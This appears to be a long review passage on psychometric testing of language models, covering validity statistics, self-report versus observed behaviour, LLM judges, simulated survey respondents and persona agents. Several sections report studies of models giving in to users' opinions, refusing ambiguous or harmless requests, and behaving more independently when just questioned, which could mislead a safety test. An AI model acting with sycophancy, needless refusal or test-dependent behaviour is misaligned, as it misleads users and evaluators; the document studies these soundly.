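In this study, "convergent validity" means that the items of a scale have high loadings, a high alpha and an average variance extracted (AVE) of at least 0.50. Campbell and Fiske would have called this reliability, because these statistics measure how closely a scale's items are related, and the study has no second method to compare the scores with. Three models met all the requirements, but LLaMA-2 did not, mainly because its purchase-intention scale had an alpha of 0.41 and an AVE of 0.36.

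All four models passed the Fornell-Larcker test. For GPT-4o, the square roots of the AVEs were between 0.88 and 0.93, and no two scales correlated above 0.62. LLaMA-2 passed even on the purchase-intention scale, which had failed the other requirements. It passed partly because its scales correlated at no more than 0.50, and noisy scores tend to correlate weakly with everything.

The HTMT ratio corrects for noise. Estimated from the published figures, the highest ratio for any model is about 0.76, for LLaMA-3. The highest for the human participants is about 0.89, which would fail the stricter cutoff. The models thus kept the three concepts further apart than people did, which is a discrepancy if they are meant to imitate shoppers.

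The high loadings are weaker evidence of validity because of how the researchers created the variation. If the random first answer is a 6 for "I will purchase products from Amazon next time I need them", a sensible continuation is another high rating for "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon". The 6 needn't imply an equally high rating for how easy the recommendations are to understand. A model that merely kept its answers to similar sentences consistent would therefore produce strong loadings within each scale and weaker correlations between scales. All 13 items are also worded positively, so a tendency to give high or low ratings would go undetected.

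The passing results show that GPT-4o treats statements about usefulness, ease and buying as three related but distinct topics, and stays consistent with a position once it has taken one. This is reasonable evidence of language comprehension, which is close to what the study set out to measure as "psychological reasoning". The results don't show that GPT-4o finds Amazon's recommendations useful or intends to buy anything.

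The study's "predictive validity" has the same limitation, because it is how well the usefulness and ease-of-use scores predict the purchase-intention score from the same questionnaire, rather than any observed purchase. Usefulness and ease of use together explained 44.3% of the variance in purchase intention for GPT-4o and 59.9% for people.

The study also claims external validity, on the grounds that usefulness and ease of use had positive, statistically significant effects on purchase intention in every model, as they did in people. But ease of use mattered far more than usefulness for people (coefficients of 0.65 and 0.22), while usefulness mattered more in all four models (0.46 against 0.30 for GPT-4o). A retailer who relied on the simulated customers would have focused on improving usefulness, when ease of use mattered more to real ones.

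## Self-report compared with behaviour

To test criterion validity, researchers compare questionnaire scores with something outside the questionnaire. For conscientiousness, that might be how often someone misses a deadline.

Expectations should be modest, because even in people a broad trait only weakly predicts any single act. Research cited in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026) found that correlations between personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

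Serapio-García and colleagues accepted an IPIP-NEO scale as having criterion validity only if its correlations with outside measures had the same direction as in people and were at least as strong. But the outside measures were also questionnaires, so even passing on every scale would provide little evidence about behaviour.

### Items written for language models

A chatbot's answers may not match its behaviour because the items describe things it doesn't do, such as going to parties or tidying a desk. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras addressed this objection by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as agreeing with users, refusing harmless requests and hedging. Of these, 240 are statements to rate from 1 to 5 ("I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for"), and about half of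 them are reverse-keyed. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses.

In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, based on 100 of the statements.

Reliability was excellent by the usual standards. Alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the five factors, and the models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with those from the last 15. The factors were nearly identical in the two halves. The factor model fit the data poorly, with a CFI of 0.65 even when items could load on several factors, so Contreras relies on this replication rather than on model fit.

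Contreras observed behaviour by giving the models 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor. The requests allowed the behaviour but did not require it. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which a model can make with or without strong opinions. Each model answered each request five times, for a total of 2,500 responses.

A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of these responses. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) acted as judges, and each rated all 2,500 responses except those from its own company's models. People and judges used the same five statements, one per factor. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

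| Factor | High scorers | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user, structure their answers, engage | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keep to the request, withhold judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests, act cautiously | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Give original, confident, opinionated answers | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
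| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed moderately well about how the models behave, but the models' self-descriptions hardly matched either. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

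Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is far from conclusive, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.70, but a second analysis that looked at each request separately offers some support. Self-reported verbosity correlated positively with people's ratings on 13 of the 20 requests, with an average of 0.22.

Self-reported verbosity did not predict how many words the models wrote (correlation 0.12), but it was somewhat better at predicting how many times they offered further help (0.35). The self-reports may therefore be somewhat accurate about how often the models add things nobody asked for, which most of the verbosity items cover.

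The two kinds of item did not agree with each other either. Contreras ranked the models once by their ratings of statements and once by their choices in described situations, and the two rankings for the same dimension correlated at −0.07 on average. Both kinds of item are self-report, so the mismatch exists within self-report, before any comparison with behaviour. Zhang, Tan and colleagues found much better agreement between ratings and choices, but they compared personas. A persona's description can influence both kinds of answer, and default models have no such description.

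An earlier version of Contreras's analysis did not reverse-score items that loaded negatively on their factor, and the resulting guardedness score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one. Fixing the error removed an apparent positive relation between self-reported and observed guardedness but did not change the main conclusion.

### Correcting for noisy ratings

Raters often disagreed about the same response, so the ratings contain a lot of noise. Noise weakens correlations, so a correlation can be low even when the underlying relation is strong. The usual remedy is the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. The same calculation raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.17 in the invented matrix of questionnaires and behaviour ratings.

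The correction assumes that each observed score is a true score plus a random error unrelated to anything else. Such errors leave the covariance between two measures unchanged, but they increase the variance of each measure. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives the true correlation. That square root is also the highest correlation we would expect to observe, because it is the value we would get if the true scores were perfectly correlated.

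Contreras estimated the reliability of people's ratings by splitting each model's ratings into random halves, correlating the halves across the 25 models, and adjusting for the smaller number of ratings in each half. This reliability was 0.62 for guardedness. The reliability of the self-reports, estimated from the two halves of the runs, was about 0.975. The highest correlation these reliabilities allow is √(0.62 × 0.975), or 0.78. Dividing the observed correlation of −0.14 by 0.78 gives −0.18.

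| Factor | Reliability of people's ratings | Ceiling | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Noise explains much of why the correlation for verbosity is below 1, but the correlations for the other four factors are still small after correction. This is clearest for guardedness, which people rated most reliably but whose correlation with self-report was still slightly negative.

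The correction does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the small number of models. For responsiveness, the 95% interval of the observed correlation has an upper limit of 0.46, or about 0.67 after correction, so a fairly strong relation remains possible. For guardedness, the upper limit is only 0.16, or about 0.21 after correction. The average correlation across all five factors has an upper limit of 0.18, or 0.28 when divided by the average ceiling of about 0.65. A strong match overall is therefore unlikely, though most of the individual factors remain uncertain.

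Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40. The 25 models also provide less information than 25 independent ones would, because some are different sizes of the same product. The verbosity factor was especially dependent on OpenAI's four models and changed considerably when Contreras left them out.

Another possibility is that the requests gave the models too few chances to show the behaviour. Only four of the 20 requests targeted guardedness, and on those four, self-report correlated at 0.35 with people's ratings (interval −0.05 to 0.62). This could be a real effect that the other 16 requests diluted, or it could be chance. Each model had only six to nine ratings on a set of four requests, and for responsiveness, self-report correlated negatively with ratings on its own four requests (−0.42). The obvious next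 experiment is to use more requests that call for caution.

### Language models as judges of language models

Self-reported responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used only the judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness rather well. Averaging several judges, or checking that they agree, would not have revealed this discrepancy if they all shared the same bias.

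Contreras checked whether the judges were only reacting to surface features. When Contreras controlled for response length, formatting and the number of exclamation marks, the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings rose to 0.67. Contreras suggests that training gives models a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which could affect both how a model describes itself and how it grades others.

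A calculation can test whether one shared quality explains all three measures. If self-report, judges and people reflect that quality with loadings a, b and c, the correlations are ab (self-report and judges), bc (judges and people) and ac (self-report and people). Multiplying the first two gives ac × b², which cannot exceed ac because b² is at most 1. The correlation between self-report and people should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31.

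The observed 0.18 is lower, which suggests that the judges and the self-reports share something else. But the interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single quality could still explain the data. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it would not have been after correcting for the five factors tested. Noise also explains some of the difference, because people rated far fewer responses than the judges did. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from one factor and 25 models.

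The judges' bias is much clearer for verbosity. Their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges treated verbosity as nearly the same as length.

### The same statements, answered in two ways

The trouble may lie less in asking models about themselves than in asking for a number. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, studied authoritarian attitudes in 17 models using four methods:

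- Closed questions: the model rates its agreement with statements from 15 published questionnaires.
- Open answers: the model discusses the same statements in its own words, and three other language models judge whether it agrees.
- Described situations: the model picks one of five courses of action in each of 120 cases, with the options in random order so that a preference for one position cancels out.
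- Realistic requests: the model carries out 1,000 political writing tasks, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics, and another language model judges whether the text endorses authoritarian views.

The researchers then calculated how well the first three methods predicted the fourth, realistic requests, across 14 of the models. The correlation was 0.01 for closed questions, 0.56 for described situations and 0.65 for open answers. The closed and open versions used the same statements, so if the difference between them is real, the rating format loses information that the model's own words contain.

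The 95% intervals are very wide: −0.47 to 0.61 for closed questions, −0.05 to 0.86 for the situations and 0.02 to 0.91 for open answers. Fourteen models are too few to establish that one method is better than another. There was also little authoritarian behaviour to predict, since the share of authoritarian texts ranged from about 1% to 8%. Einwiller and colleagues conclude that the cheaper methods give a useful signal but cannot replace realistic tests when precision is important.

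Contreras's warning about judges applies here too, because a version of Google's Gemma 4 helped to judge both the open answers and the realistic texts. Its preferences could have raised the correlation between them. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the described situations needed no judge and did nearly as well. These results make it worth checking whether the situation items in the 25-model study predicted behaviour better than the statements did, which Contreras did not report.

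Internal consistency did not indicate which format worked. Some closed questionnaires had alphas above 0.7, but others had much lower alphas, particularly those that cover several aspects of authoritarianism. Open-ended answers improved the fit of the factor models but not the reliability.

### Chatbots with an assigned personality

The models in a panel may differ little in personality by default. Researchers can create larger differences by telling a model what personality to have, and then check whether its self-ratings and behaviour both change.

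In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o. They instructed each chatbot to be extremely high or extremely low on one Big Five trait and gave it a task, such as interviewing candidates, planning trips or comforting someone in distress. The chatbots answered three personality questionnaires. Then 500 people each talked to one chatbot and rated its personality on one of those questionnaires, a 15-item short form.

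Agreement between the three questionnaires averaged 0.85. Agreement between the chatbots' self-ratings and the users' ratings was 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.50 for the other four traits. The self-rated traits tended to correlate more strongly with one another than the user-rated traits did, so the self-ratings distinguished less clearly between traits.

Zou and colleagues interpret this as a low level of consistency, but the comparison understates consistency because each chatbot's behaviour score comes from one person's impression. If a single impression had a reliability of 0.40 and the self-rating 0.90, the highest correlation we could expect between them would be √(0.40 × 0.90) = 0.60, and the 0.58 for agreeableness would be close to that maximum. These reliabilities are hypothetical, and estimating the real ones would require several users per chatbot. Even without correcting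 for reliability, 0.58 compares well with the correlations between traits and behaviour in people.

The results also depended on whether the trait could show in the chatbot's job. Users gave the agreeable job interviewers an average of 4.20 out of 5 for agreeableness and the disagreeable ones 1.57. For extraversion, the averages were 3.70 and 3.40. Users rated emotional-support chatbots with high and low conscientiousness almost identically (3.93 and 3.97), perhaps because a conversation about a failed exam reveals little about how organized a chatbot is.

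Serapio-García and colleagues developed the method for assigning these personalities. It uses 104 trait adjectives and sets each trait at one of nine levels by adding words such as "extremely" to an adjective. They also report that the assigned personality verifiably influenced the social media posts that models wrote.

Agreement between a model's questionnaire answers and the posts it writes is better evidence of validity than agreement between questionnaires, because writing a post is a different kind of task from choosing a number. But the prompts for both tasks contained the same adjectives. If a model told to be extremely energetic rates itself as energetic and writes energetic posts, it has followed the same instruction in both tasks. A developer could use the questionnaire to check that the instruction worked, but not to learn what the model is like without it.

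Personas seem to affect decisions less than style. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy, here the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after the user gave an opposing opinion. Agreeable people conform more, so the persona should have made the models change their answers more often.

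The researchers used regressions to predict from a model's scores whether it had the persona. Self-reported agreeableness predicted this very strongly, with coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 depending on the persona's wording. The coefficients for sycophancy were between −0.05 and 0.32. A second persona, with high self-control, raised self-reported self-control but had no significant effect on risk-taking in a card game.

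A persona can thus make a model describe itself as agreeable without making it much more likely to give in. This may be consistent with the chatbot study, where users rated warmth and rudeness in conversation, which a model can adjust in every sentence. Holding to an opinion on a moral dilemma is a narrower behaviour, and it is only modestly related to agreeableness even in people.

### Questions about a specific act

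Han and colleagues also tested the 12 models without trait personas. They compared self-reports on the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire with risk-taking, implicit social bias, two aspects of honesty, and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the relations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model had 82% of its relations in the expected direction and was the only model clearly above chance.

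The design made a positive result unlikely. For each model, the researchers varied only the general system prompt, the temperature and the run, so its scores differed only slightly and mostly by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's average self-description is accurate, as with the repeated runs that Peereboom and colleagues analysed.

Several of the same researchers examined these objections in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They suspected that Big Five items were too general, and that earlier studies had made the task too hard by putting the questionnaire and the behaviour in separate conversations. They therefore used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that a person's intention to act depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Its items concern a particular act and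 situation, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is generally cautious.

Eleven models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, answered questionnaires and then performed four tasks. Each questionnaire described one of two approaches to the task, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The researchers tested each approach under 27 combinations of settings, which gave 54 observations per model and task. They never told the models to act consistently with their answers.

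For each task, the table gives the average within-model correlation for the measure that predicted it best. A positive number means that models acted more in line with an approach when they had endorsed it more strongly.

| Task | Measure | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
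| Risk-taking in a card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the first three tasks averaged 0.40 across all the measures, which is in the range for people's intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. Reliability probably doesn't explain this difference in how well the scales predicted behaviour, because their internal consistency was similar. The four Big Five scales in the comparison had average alphas of 0.61 to 0.72, and the scales about specific acts had 0.52 to 0.71. The researchers calculated these alphas from questionnaires the models answered in separate conversations, under the same 27 settings.

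The results from separate conversations are more relevant to testing a model before release, because users will not begin by giving it a questionnaire. In these conversations, self-reported sycophancy was no longer related to behaviour. The models almost never gave in to an opposing opinion when they had just answered questions about independent judgement in the same conversation. In a separate conversation, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave in most of the time. The questionnaire had changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, so a safety test that began with it would have made these models look much more independent than they are.

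The correlation for honesty mostly persisted after the separation, but largely because of three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 or more, while seven of the other eight had 0.15 or less. When all four tasks were combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

The result for implicit bias is harder to interpret. When models stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, their word associations were more stereotyped. The researchers count this as support for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. But this reading fits poorly with their choice of the task, which they had included partly because intentions should not predict behaviour on it. Whatever the reason for the reversal, anyone who took the stated intentions at face value would wrongly expect them to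 go with less stereotyped associations.

Some of the positive correlations may also arise because each questionnaire covers two approaches. If a model always prefers independence to deference and always acts independently, its endorsement and behaviour will both favour independence. This produces a strong correlation across the 54 observations even if the 27 settings make no difference. The model's self-description would be accurate in a sense, but the correlation would effectively be based on two data points, one for each approach.

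To check this, the researchers took the difference between the two approaches under each setting and correlated the differences. The correlation rose to 0.46 for the card game, fell to −0.02 for sycophancy, and changed sign to 0.16 for implicit bias. The check does not work for honesty because its two approaches are not opposites. No task therefore gave a clear positive result on both this check and the separation of conversations.

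When 30 detailed personas replaced the varied settings, self-reports became more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But no model that had lost its overall correlation regained it, and the correlation for honesty dropped from 0.53 to 0.38.

Big Five scores were somewhat informative. Across the 11 models, those that rated themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card game on average, as people do. But this was one of eight such comparisons, and another was significant in the wrong direction, so the result should be tested on more models before anyone relies on it.

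### Changing a trait inside the model

Researchers can also look for personality-related patterns without asking the model to rate itself. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) examined the internal activity of one 8-billion-parameter model, using a tool that splits this activity into many features. For each Big Five trait, they collected 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, one typical of a high scorer and one of a low scorer, and looked for features that were active mainly for one kind of reaction.

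The feature chosen for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and in 31 of the others. After all the reactions were reworded, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature was not just responding to particular words. Strengthening or weakening the chosen features shifted the model's choices towards or away from the corresponding trait in a separate set of situations, and changed its performance on tests of social ability.

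This is direct evidence that internal features can influence trait-like behaviour across situations, at least in one small language model. It does not validate the questionnaires, because the researchers set the strength of each feature themselves. An experiment could measure how active the features are in different models or personas and test whether self-ratings rise and fall with that activity.

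## Simulated human samples: when reliability is too high

Silicon sampling rests on the claim that when a model answers under a few hundred personas, its answers resemble those of a few hundred real people. The model itself doesn't need to have any traits. The aim is to match the alpha of the human sample, so a high alpha is not good in itself.

### The human alpha as the target

Suppose the items of a six-item scale have a mean correlation of 0.3 in people. By the standardized formula, alpha is 6 × 0.3 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.72. If the mean correlation is 0.6 in simulated respondents, their alpha is 6 × 0.6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 0.90. By the usual labels, reliability has improved from acceptable to excellent, but 0.90 is as far from the human value of 0.72 as 0.54 would be, so the simulation is equally inaccurate in either case.

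The error can lead a researcher who uses simulated data to plan a study to recruit too few people. Suppose two such scales measure traits whose true correlation is 0.40, and alpha equals reliability. Measurement error lowers the observed correlation to 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 in the simulation and 0.40 × 0.72 = 0.29 in people. For an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, a study needs about 58 participants if it is 0.36, but about 92 if it is 0.29.

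### Thirty-seven models and 263 employees

*Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit that Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė published in August 2026, tests models against this standard. The human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items in spring 2020. The items form 12 subscales on work performance, work engagement and attitudes to change at work. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees. Each profile had eleven fields, including age, education, position, and the employee's ratings of how intense and personally relevant recent changes at work had been. The models were not given the employees' answers to the 68 items.

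Alpha was higher for the model than for the human sample in 79% of comparisons, each of which covered one model and one subscale. The median difference was 0.05. On a six-item subscale with a human alpha of 0.82, that corresponds to a rise in the mean correlation between items from about 0.43 to 0.53. McDonald's omega showed essentially the same gap, so reporting omega instead would not have removed it.

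The models also separated the concepts less clearly than people did. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio exceeded the stricter cutoff of 0.85 for 4 of the 12 pairs of subscales in people (33%) and for an average of 67% of the pairs in the models. Only Qwen3.5-397B matched the human rate. In the technology-acceptance study, models separated the concepts more clearly than people did, but the differences between respondents in that study came from a random first answer rather than from profiles that can influence every answer.

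| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of subscales with a ratio above 0.85 | 33% | 67% (average) |
| Share of common variance due to one general factor, work performance | 0.45 | 0.58 (average) |
| Standard deviation of one respondent's answers across items | 1.19 | 0.79 (average) |
| Answers at either end of the scale | 27% | About 5% (average) |

The last two rows show how narrow the simulated answers were. Together, these differences made simulated respondents easy to recognise. The researchers trained classifiers to tell them from real ones and scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, while the median across the 37 models was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97.

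### Answering from a summary

The alphas are probably high because a persona is only a summary of a person. An employee who generally welcomes change may still dread new software because the last update deleted her files. Such quirks affect one item and not the others, so they lower the correlations between items. An agent given only her age, education and position lacks the information to reproduce them.

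Simulated answers can be both too consistent and too narrowly spread because the agents reproduce too little of the quirks and random error in human answers. Suppose each human item has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from the trait and 0.7 from quirks and random error. The items then correlate at 0.3. If the agents keep the trait variance but reduce the rest to 0.2, the items correlate at 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. On a six-item scale, alpha rises from 0.72 to 0.90, as in the earlier example, and the variance of each item falls by half.

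In the audit, 31 models answered the item "I don't like changes" 20 times for each of 30 employees. On average, a model's answers for an employee correlated at only 0.05 with the employee's own answer. They correlated at −0.72 with the employee's rating of how relevant the changes were, compared with −0.14 in people. The models apparently treated a low relevance rating as a sign of disliking change. If a model uses this rating in the same way for many items, its answers to those items will rise and fall together. The audit does not test this explanation directly.

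Better models may not solve the problem, because the profiles contain so little information about how a person will answer. In a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) fitted a regression to real employees' answers, using the same profile fields as predictors. Its forecasts were only 1.0% better than using the answer frequencies of other employees. A realistic simulation would therefore have to invent individual differences that the profiles don't predict, in about the right amount.

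The follow-up also covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It compares successive releases in ten product lines on a score that combines several kinds of similarity to the human data. In five lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score clearly higher in any line.

Asking models to answer more like humans did not help much either. The researchers told six models to use the whole scale and answer with the natural variability of a real person. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers rose from 0.82 to 0.99, but the pattern of correlations between items did not become more humanlike. Adding three real employees' answers to the prompt changed almost nothing.

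### A simple baseline and false effects

The combined score gives a weight of 25% each to the distribution of answers and the correlations between items, 20% each to alpha and an indirect effect, and 10% to differences between demographic groups. The alpha part is 1 minus the gap between the model's alpha and the human one, so an alpha above the human value lowers the score as much as one equally far below it. This part hardly separates the 37 models, which all scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on it. It uses the full attitudes-to-change scale, on which the human alpha was already 0.92, so even perfectly consistent answers would lose only 0.08.

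The best model in the audit, MiniMax M3, had a combined score of 0.81. A Gaussian copula fitted to data from the 163 employees whose profiles the models had not received scored 0.82. A Gaussian copula is a statistical procedure that uses no language model and generates random answers with roughly the same distributions and correlations as the data it is fitted to.

The comparison somewhat favors the copula, which was fitted to real answers to the same questionnaire, while the models were not. Someone with no survey data could not use a copula. The ranking also depends on the weights given to each measure. When the indirect effect and group differences counted for more, the best model scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70. Still, a researcher who already has answers from 163 people gains little by adding a language model.

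Real answers from the same 100 employees scored 0.89, but those employees were also in the 263-person reference. In the follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared everything with the 100 employees alone, and a second group of 100 real people scored below the best models. So we can't conclude from the combined score that the best models are worse than a fresh human sample of this size. The classifier and the heterotrait-monotrait ratios are better evidence of a difference.

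Overly consistent answers can also produce false findings. In people, a good attitude to change went with higher engagement, which went with better self-rated performance. This indirect effect was 0.16, compared with a median of 0.42 in the models.

*Plausible but Not Valid* also reports seven indirect effects that were not distinguishable from zero in people. In the models' pooled answers, four of the seven were significant and larger than 0.10. One would expect this if a few profile fields influence every answer, because almost any variable will then seem to connect two others.

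The pooled data had 3,673 simulated respondents, so they could reveal much smaller effects than the data from 263 people could. One of the four effects was 0.09 in people and 0.22 in the models, so it may be a real effect that the simulation exaggerated. But the individual models, with only about 100 respondents each, still produced a median of two such effects out of seven.

### A matching alpha is not enough

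Simulated answers can match the alpha of human answers without matching their distribution. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares simulated and human answers about using PCs and mobile devices. The simulated alphas were about 0.94, within 0.02 of the human values, but the variances were only 41% to 51% of the human ones. Almost no simulated answers fell at the lower end of the scale, partly because the model tended to express non-use as "not really" rather than "not at all".

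Alpha hardly changed because the item variances and the variance of the total score shrank in similar proportions. A narrower range of answers raises alpha only if the variance specific to each item shrinks more than the variance the items share. *Plausible but Not Valid* gives the narrow range of answers as a cause of the high alphas, but the range alone is not enough to explain them.

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, tested whether more detailed personas help. They based about 270 agents on participants in an American survey and gave them four scales about retirement planning. In one version, the model (Qwen3 14B) received seven demographic facts about each person. In the other, it also received an average of 465 of the person's survey answers. The human alphas come from an earlier study of 270 working adults.

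| Scale | People | Demographic facts only | With survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the future | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge of retirement planning | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Tolerance of financial risk | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Retirement saving | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The agents with less information matched the human alphas better than the detailed agents did. Garzón and colleagues regard this as misleading, because on the first scale the agents with less information had higher correlations between items (0.25 against 0.15) and about half the item variance. The argument about correlations is weak, because with six items the human alpha of 0.75 implies a mean correlation of about 0.33, which is higher than 0.25. The researchers did not have the individual human answers from the earlier study, so they could not compare the agents' variances with those of people.

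A separate experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it compared the agents with the real participants in a European survey. The detailed agents came closer to the human distribution of answers on 12 of 15 questions. So a close match in alpha on one survey was a poor predictor of which agents would resemble people on another.

The lower alphas of 0.55 and 0.60 would also fit the idea that detailed personas restore some of the missing quirks. But alpha fell well below the human value on those two scales, and it did not fall on the other two.

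*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) describes a model trained on complete questionnaires from real people. The paper uses the difference between generated and human alphas only as a diagnostic. It does not train the model to match the human alpha or treat a match as proof of validity. This seems sensible, since a developer could match the human alpha by adding the right amount of random noise to every answer.

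### Agents that are meant to keep a role

A high alpha can still be a reasonable goal when agents are meant to play a part. If a nurse practises on a simulated patient who is anxious and withdrawn, the patient should not become cheerful halfway through the course. In *Elder-Sim*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built agents for this kind of use in elderly care.

Wang and colleagues tested six agents, three playing older adults and three playing care providers. Each agent's prompt specified a level from 1 to 5 for each Big Five trait. Each agent responded five times to each of ten scenarios, such as a family conflict or a reluctance to take medication. Wang and colleagues used a rubric to score the personality expressed in the responses, and compared four versions of the system, each adding something to the previous one.

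| Version | Alpha | Agreement between repeats (intraclass correlation) | Accuracy in telling roles apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.86 | 83.3% |
| Adds a memory of earlier events | 0.71 | 0.87 | 88.9% |
| Adds a structured account of the character's beliefs and coping habits | 0.89 | 0.92 | 94.4% |
| Adds further training on data from a Chinese survey of older people | 0.94 | 0.96 | 97.2% |

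Memory alone barely affected alpha, so remembering facts about a character's life evidently does not guarantee a steady personality. The account of beliefs raised alpha considerably. It follows cognitive behavioural therapy and links a character's history and beliefs to the thoughts and feelings that a situation triggers.

The benefit of the extra training is less certain. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas the platform's default model had 14 billion, so the last step may have changed the model's size as well as its training. The last gain in accuracy may also be only one more correct answer, since the four percentages match scores of 30, 32, 34 and 35 out of 36.

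The results show that six agents kept fairly well to the roles in their prompts. This is weak evidence about how a larger group of more similar agents would behave, because an older patient and a geriatrician are easy to tell apart. Such contrasts also raise alpha and the agreement between repeats.

These results don't show that the agents behave like elderly people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agents with real older adults' behaviour over time, with clinicians' assessments or with health outcomes. Yet they propose using such agents to try out care interventions before testing them on patients. Too much consistency could be a fault for that purpose, because a real widower may be anxious about his health but relaxed about money, and a programme against loneliness is supposed to change how he responds.

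Researchers could check this by giving the ten scenarios to real older adults and scoring their responses with the same rubric. If the human alpha were 0.75, the prompt-only version would be closer to it than the finished system.

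## Does high reliability show that a model has a trait?

Researchers sometimes infer a trait from a high alpha. For example, they might conclude that GPT-4o has a certain level of extraversion because its answers to the extraversion items are consistent with one another. This inference depends on five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What can test it | Evidence from earlier sections |
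|---|---|---|
| The items vary together | Alpha, lambda 6 | GPT-4o's alphas were 0.95 to 0.97 across personas |
| One common cause explains this | Factor models, hierarchical omega | GPT-4's average alpha was 0.90, but a one-factor model fitted its answers badly |
| That cause is the trait in the scale's name | Balanced keying, correlations with other traits, dissimilar methods | GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for different traits correlated at 0.55 on average |
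| The trait belongs to the model and not to the prompt or persona | A panel of models without personas | Response bias explained 81% to 90% of the differences among 56 such models |
| The trait shapes conduct outside the test | Observed behaviour | The self-reports of 25 models correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of what they did |

Alpha tests only the first claim. It cannot show that the items have a common cause, even when the respondents are people. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias, Ponce and colleagues, 2020) describes three studies in which Andrew Maul gave people meaningless questionnaires. In the first, Maul replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai" in a questionnaire about whether people can change how intelligent they are. Alpha was 0.91. A questionnaire of Latin-looking filler text had an alpha of 0.96, and so did one with numbered blanks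 in place of statements.

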